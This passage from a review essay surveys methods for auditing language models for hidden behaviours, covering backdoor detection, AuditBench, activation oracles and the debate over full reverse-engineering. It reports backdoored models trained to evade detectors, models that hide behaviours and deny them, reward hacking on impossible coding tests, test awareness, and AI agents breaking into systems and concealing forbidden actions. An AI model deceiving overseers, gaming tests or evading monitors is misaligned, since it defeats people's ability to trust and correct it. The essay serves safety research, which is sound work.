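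The attribution signal contained some information that differed from the activation signal. Across tasks and layers, the SAE detector's performance correlated at 0.99 with that of the Mahalanobis detector on activations, while the correlation for attribution with LOF was only 0.60. In some layers, activations did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better. However, simply combining the two signals did not improve the results.

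Activations and attribution both have an advantage over checking outputs. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the same answer as Alice's correct one, so you can't tell from the answer which rule the model used. On those questions, LOF scored 0.841 with activations and 0.844 with attribution on Mistral. A detector that rephrased the question and measured how much the answer changed scored 0.482.

### Functional attribution

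A third approach is to change a model's weights rather than read its activations or trace its connections. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to the weights and record how the loss on each input changes. A higher loss means that the model's original answer has become less likely. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together.

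Suppose a trusted input has losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 under four versions of the weights. Another normal input might have losses of 2, 6, 4 and 8, which have a correlation of 1 with the trusted input's losses. An input that triggers a different mechanism might have losses of 2, 1, 4 and 3, for a correlation of 0. The detector flags inputs whose losses have a low average correlation with those of the trusted set.

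Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. The table gives the AUROC for language models after the longest training in each setting.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
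| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B trained to evade the Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The results in the last two rows are the most impressive, because activation-based detectors struggled there. But the training in the last row targeted only a Mahalanobis detector. Someone who knew about functional attribution might be able to train a model to evade it too.

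Keenan and colleagues scored defences for image classifiers on how well they blocked attacks and preserved accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cut the attack's success rate by 90 percentage points and accuracy by 4 would score (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. Their method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence.

Functional attribution also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on a quirky addition task. The task was easier than Johnston and colleagues' version, because the test questions were no harder than the training ones and the detector could analyse all of them together. Some activation detectors had already reached 1.000 on the harder version. On images unlike the training data, functional attribution was only about as good as existing methods. It takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with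 roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors.

### How much credit belongs to circuits?

CRV is the only method here that uses traced circuits and clearly beat both activations and output statistics. Researchers could measure how much of its lead comes from tracing by giving a classifier the activations of the transcoder features at a single token, then adding the influence scores and connections and measuring the improvement. None of these studies ran that test. The study of quirky models came closest. It applied the same scoring rules to activations and to estimated effects on the output, and the estimated effects brought no consistent gain. But it measured the effects of whole heads without tracing the edges between them, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from full circuits.

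Circuits could also make an existing detector more trustworthy. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) builds one attribution graph for a probe and another for the model's output, then ablates the nodes that appear only in the first graph, only in the second, or in both. If a probe for errors depended mostly on nodes that the output doesn't use, its accuracy on familiar problems would be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

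## Can either method rule out hidden behaviour?

To rule out a hidden behaviour, an auditor has to show that no part of a model produces it on any input. This is harder than catching mistakes of a known kind, and harder still if nobody has described the behaviour. A small network shows the problem. It takes a whole number x from 0 to 1,000 and computes

output = h1 + h2

where h1 = x and h2 = max(0, 100 · (x − 999)).

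| x | h1 | h2 | Output | Output after setting h2 to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 999 | 999 | 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

An auditor who tries every number up to 999 will find that the output always equals x and h2 is always zero. A probe can't learn anything from a unit that never changes. Circuit discovery on the same inputs will drop h2, because ablating it has no effect, and the remaining circuit will be perfectly faithful. Both methods need somebody to choose what to look for, and an auditor who never thought of trying 1,000 has no reason to look for this behaviour.

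Anyone who reads the weights can see that h2 becomes active above 999. This is much harder in a language model, where many parts may matter only on rare inputs, most of them presumably harmless. Hidden behaviour may also require several parts at once. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could contribute to a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active.

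### Searching without naming the behaviour

Some activation-level methods don't require anyone to name the behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a second model that they assume is clean. They train the second model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they compare the two models on other prompts:

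mismatch = sum over layers of ‖reference activation − suspect activation‖

In the small network, a reference trained on numbers up to 999 would presumably learn that h2 is always zero. The mismatch would be zero on those numbers and 100 at x = 1,000.

The auditor still has to try 1,000, or something similar enough to also produce a mismatch. One of the suspect models quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behaviour scored about 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored about 3 above. Haselhorst and colleagues then ranked 518 groups of prompts by mismatch for each of eight models with backdoors. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups all came first, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order.

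A language model with no information about the backdoors wrote these prompts. But the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to include some prompts like that. If a trigger were unlike every prompt in the collection, the method would probably miss it. Like a distance score, the method could also miss a behaviour that was common in the training prompts. People can also train models to hide behaviour from internal monitors, so finding nothing doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

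### AuditBench

Researchers measure how often audits succeed by using model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 of them, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Further training, in a milder and a stronger version, made them less likely to admit to it.

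An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was correct. The table gives some of the results.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | What the tool uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of many plain-text passages | Outputs | 58.0% |
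| Many user messages written by the model itself | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the tool supplied | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Outputs | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

Five of the sets included a tool that reads or changes activations: an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle, or one of two kinds of steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction. None included a tool that traces circuits, so AuditBench provides no evidence about whether tracing circuits would work better.

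The activation tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. That average includes honesty steering, which did 11 percentage points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. The best output-based tool reached 86.6% on the same models. On models with the stronger training, the activation tools averaged nearly 4 points worse than chat alone.

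A tool can make an audit worse by distracting the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. The agent also missed real evidence that one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE returned features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and failed to identify the behaviour. A failed audit therefore doesn't show that the activations contained no evidence, and a more capable agent might find more of it.

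The activation tools clearly helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, though it also did so in 15 with each of two output-based tools. None of the activation tools helped the agent discover that models praised Anthropic researchers. On the models with milder training, the agent discovered this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by having the model write user messages, because the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic.

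These success rates are too low for a clean audit to rule out much. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and that an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour is

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5%

For the hardest group of models, where the average success rate was 22.2%, the chance would be 8.0%. The real figures could be worse, because the agent was told to find a planted behaviour and every model had one. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

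### Activation oracles as auditors

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, on models with three kinds of secret. Some models hinted at a word without saying it. Others answered as if the user were a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender, and others followed encoded instructions without revealing them.

The oracles outperformed earlier methods that use a model's internals on all three kinds of secret. They named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They also matched or beat the best output-based method on two of the three. But the researchers already knew what to look for and asked about each kind of secret directly, and the oracles still usually failed to name the secret word.

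In another test, Karvonen and colleagues used six models that had been trained further to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They ran each model and its original on the same prompt, subtracted the original's activations from the altered model's, and gave the oracle the difference. They asked the oracle only what was happening in the text, and an agent used the reply to guess what had changed.

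The guesses averaged about 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the training, such as risky finance. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model, which may not have been possible because most of the models behaved normally on other subjects. The average matched that of an earlier method that needed tuning for each task, and was slightly better than those of the output-based methods. This is evidence that activations can reveal a change nobody has named, if the auditor has the original model.

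### How the training affects the audit

Model organisms may be easier to audit than models that acquire a behaviour by accident. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, using 61 small models that each had one of three harmless quirks. Some treated false claims about baking cakes as true, some favoured Italian food, and some kept mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They trained 96 more models to imitate the answers of models that already had a quirk.

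Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in the imitators. They also did poorly when the researchers had built the quirk into a reproduction of the model's original training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained quirks may be easier to detect partly because the training text is unnatural. If so, an audit tool could score well by detecting traces of that text, and a behaviour acquired in ordinary training might not leave such traces.

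Karvonen and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the training of some of their models to reduce this problem. Szablewski and colleagues tested the same precaution in eight comparisons. Mixing in unrelated data made the oracles substantially less accurate in two, more accurate in two, and made little difference in four.

The audits also generally worked better when researchers could compare a model with the original it was trained from, but a company auditing a new frontier model may have no suitable original. The tested models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust an audit tool that has been tried on only one kind of model organism. All the main tests read or steered activations, so they don't show whether circuit analysis would be less sensitive to the training method.

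### What deeper access buys

Outside auditors often see only a model's outputs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks as probes to measure what auditors could gain from access to a model's internals. One task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

| What the probe could read | Training transcripts | Average AUROC |
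|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 100 | about 0.73 |
| Outputs only | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| Outputs and one layer of activations | 100 | 0.92 |
| Outputs and one layer of activations | 3,000 | 0.98 |

With activations from one layer, 100 transcripts were worth slightly more than 3,000 without them. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With every layer available and 3,000 transcripts, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by switching from its usual answer, AUROC was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, slightly worse than guessing. Training on more transcripts often worsened performance on new kinds of lie. In the training data, a system prompt had told the model to lie, so the probes may have partly learned to detect that instruction. Deeper access therefore helped most with behaviour that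 the auditor already had examples of.

How much internal access helps also depends on the audit. Outputs were nearly sufficient for estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently. The model's prediction alone was no better than chance (AUROC 0.50) at detecting whether a developer had secretly substituted the model's response to another input, but internal access helped considerably. Goyal and colleagues tested only probes, so their results don't show how much access to the weights might help someone tracing circuits.

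In one contest, auditors with access to a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team limited to the model's outputs did not. This is encouraging, but the training data may have helped as much as the weights.

Real auditors may get much less access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, spending six days on seven agreed questions. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved.

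### The case for partial understanding

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) argues that researchers should choose a practical task, try the simplest methods first, and judge their work by whether it helps with that task.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero on Anthropic's existing tests, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Researchers calculated a direction for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to trace a circuit, and sparse autoencoders worked no better than this direction. The intervention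 might have caused some of the bad behaviour, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that checking for such side effects is a core difficulty.

The post also gives technical reasons to doubt that complete reverse-engineering is achievable. SAEs and similar dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Backup components make causal tests hard to interpret. Modern agents take many steps and use outside tools, so explaining how a model chooses one token covers only a small part of what it does. According to the post, there is also no sign that training models to be interpretable, as Gao and colleagues did with sparse weights, will become cheap enough for frontier models.

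The team's experience with SAEs also supports using practical tests. It spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but found it hard to tell what the improvements meant. The prediction that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data mostly proved false when researchers tested it. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody expected, and describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

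Anthropic's team has since made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now prioritises work that can improve safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what it does. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team is therefore working on monitors that read activations. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what caused such incidents.

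Activation monitoring might reveal things that a model's outputs do not, as in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time. In most of the evaluations, the model almost never mentioned being tested in its written reasoning. The descriptions may be wrong, but they can give investigators something further to check.

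In an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda sees no realistic way to understand a model well enough to provide the robust guarantees that some people want. Nanda argues in a 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that interpretability should be one of several checks. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, describes the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

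Using several checks helps if they miss different behaviours. Three independent checks that each miss half of hidden behaviours will together miss one in eight. If they all miss the same half, using three is no better than using one. AuditBench provides some evidence that different methods miss different behaviours. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone.

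A new assessment of OpenAI's models will use a similar mixture of evidence. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), reports that Apollo Research will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire will study the models' internals as part of the same programme.

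### The case for full reverse-engineering

Tests alone can't show what a model will do on inputs unlike those tested. In the opening example, even 1,000 successful tests don't show what happens at x = 1,000, but the weights show it immediately. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict a failure on long lists, and Gross and colleagues' proofs covered every input to their small transformers. Defenders of full reverse-engineering hold that only this kind of mechanistic account could support claims about how a large model behaves on untested inputs.

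With a complete account of a network, researchers would also not need to name the behaviour first. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the essay on clean neurons, Cammarata argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing and so should make the next one easier. Cammarata also suspects that "deception" is too coarse a label, and that researchers will find the finer structure behind deceptive behaviour only by looking. Someone who starts with a probe for deception might never find that structure.

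One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* similarly complains that practical comparisons favour whatever beats output-based methods now, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. One reply to the commenter is that most progress is incremental, and that incremental work can substantially reduce risk.

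Many researchers still pursue the ambitious aim. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that it occupies the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff.

### Cost, coverage and unexplained parts

Full reverse-engineering may be starting to need less human labour. When Google DeepMind's team explained its decision in 2025, it was reasonable to doubt that people could ever examine every part of a frontier model. Tigges and colleagues have since used AI agents to describe a large model's neurons automatically, which weakens that objection. But describing neurons one at a time doesn't explain how they work together.

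Checking a whole network is a harder problem. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, according to the Hindustan Times. If Cammarata's estimate that 70% have one main meaning holds throughout the model, about 92,000 do not. The model also has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and Nanda's pointed-objects example concerns one such pair. If researchers could show from the weights that most pairs cannot interact harmfully, nobody would need to check every pair, but they have not shown this for a large language model. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Chris Olah of Anthropic has raised the possibility that much of what networks contain is "effectively unobservable dark matter".

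How much partial understanding helps depends on what the auditor wants to claim. A probe that catches a third of hidden behaviours is useful if other checks miss some of them, even if nobody can explain the rest of the model. Partial understanding is much less useful for ruling out a behaviour, because the unexplained part of the model could produce it. Gross and colleagues assumed the worst about that part and got useful guarantees for small transformers, but in a large model the unexplained parts could easily outweigh everything researchers understand.
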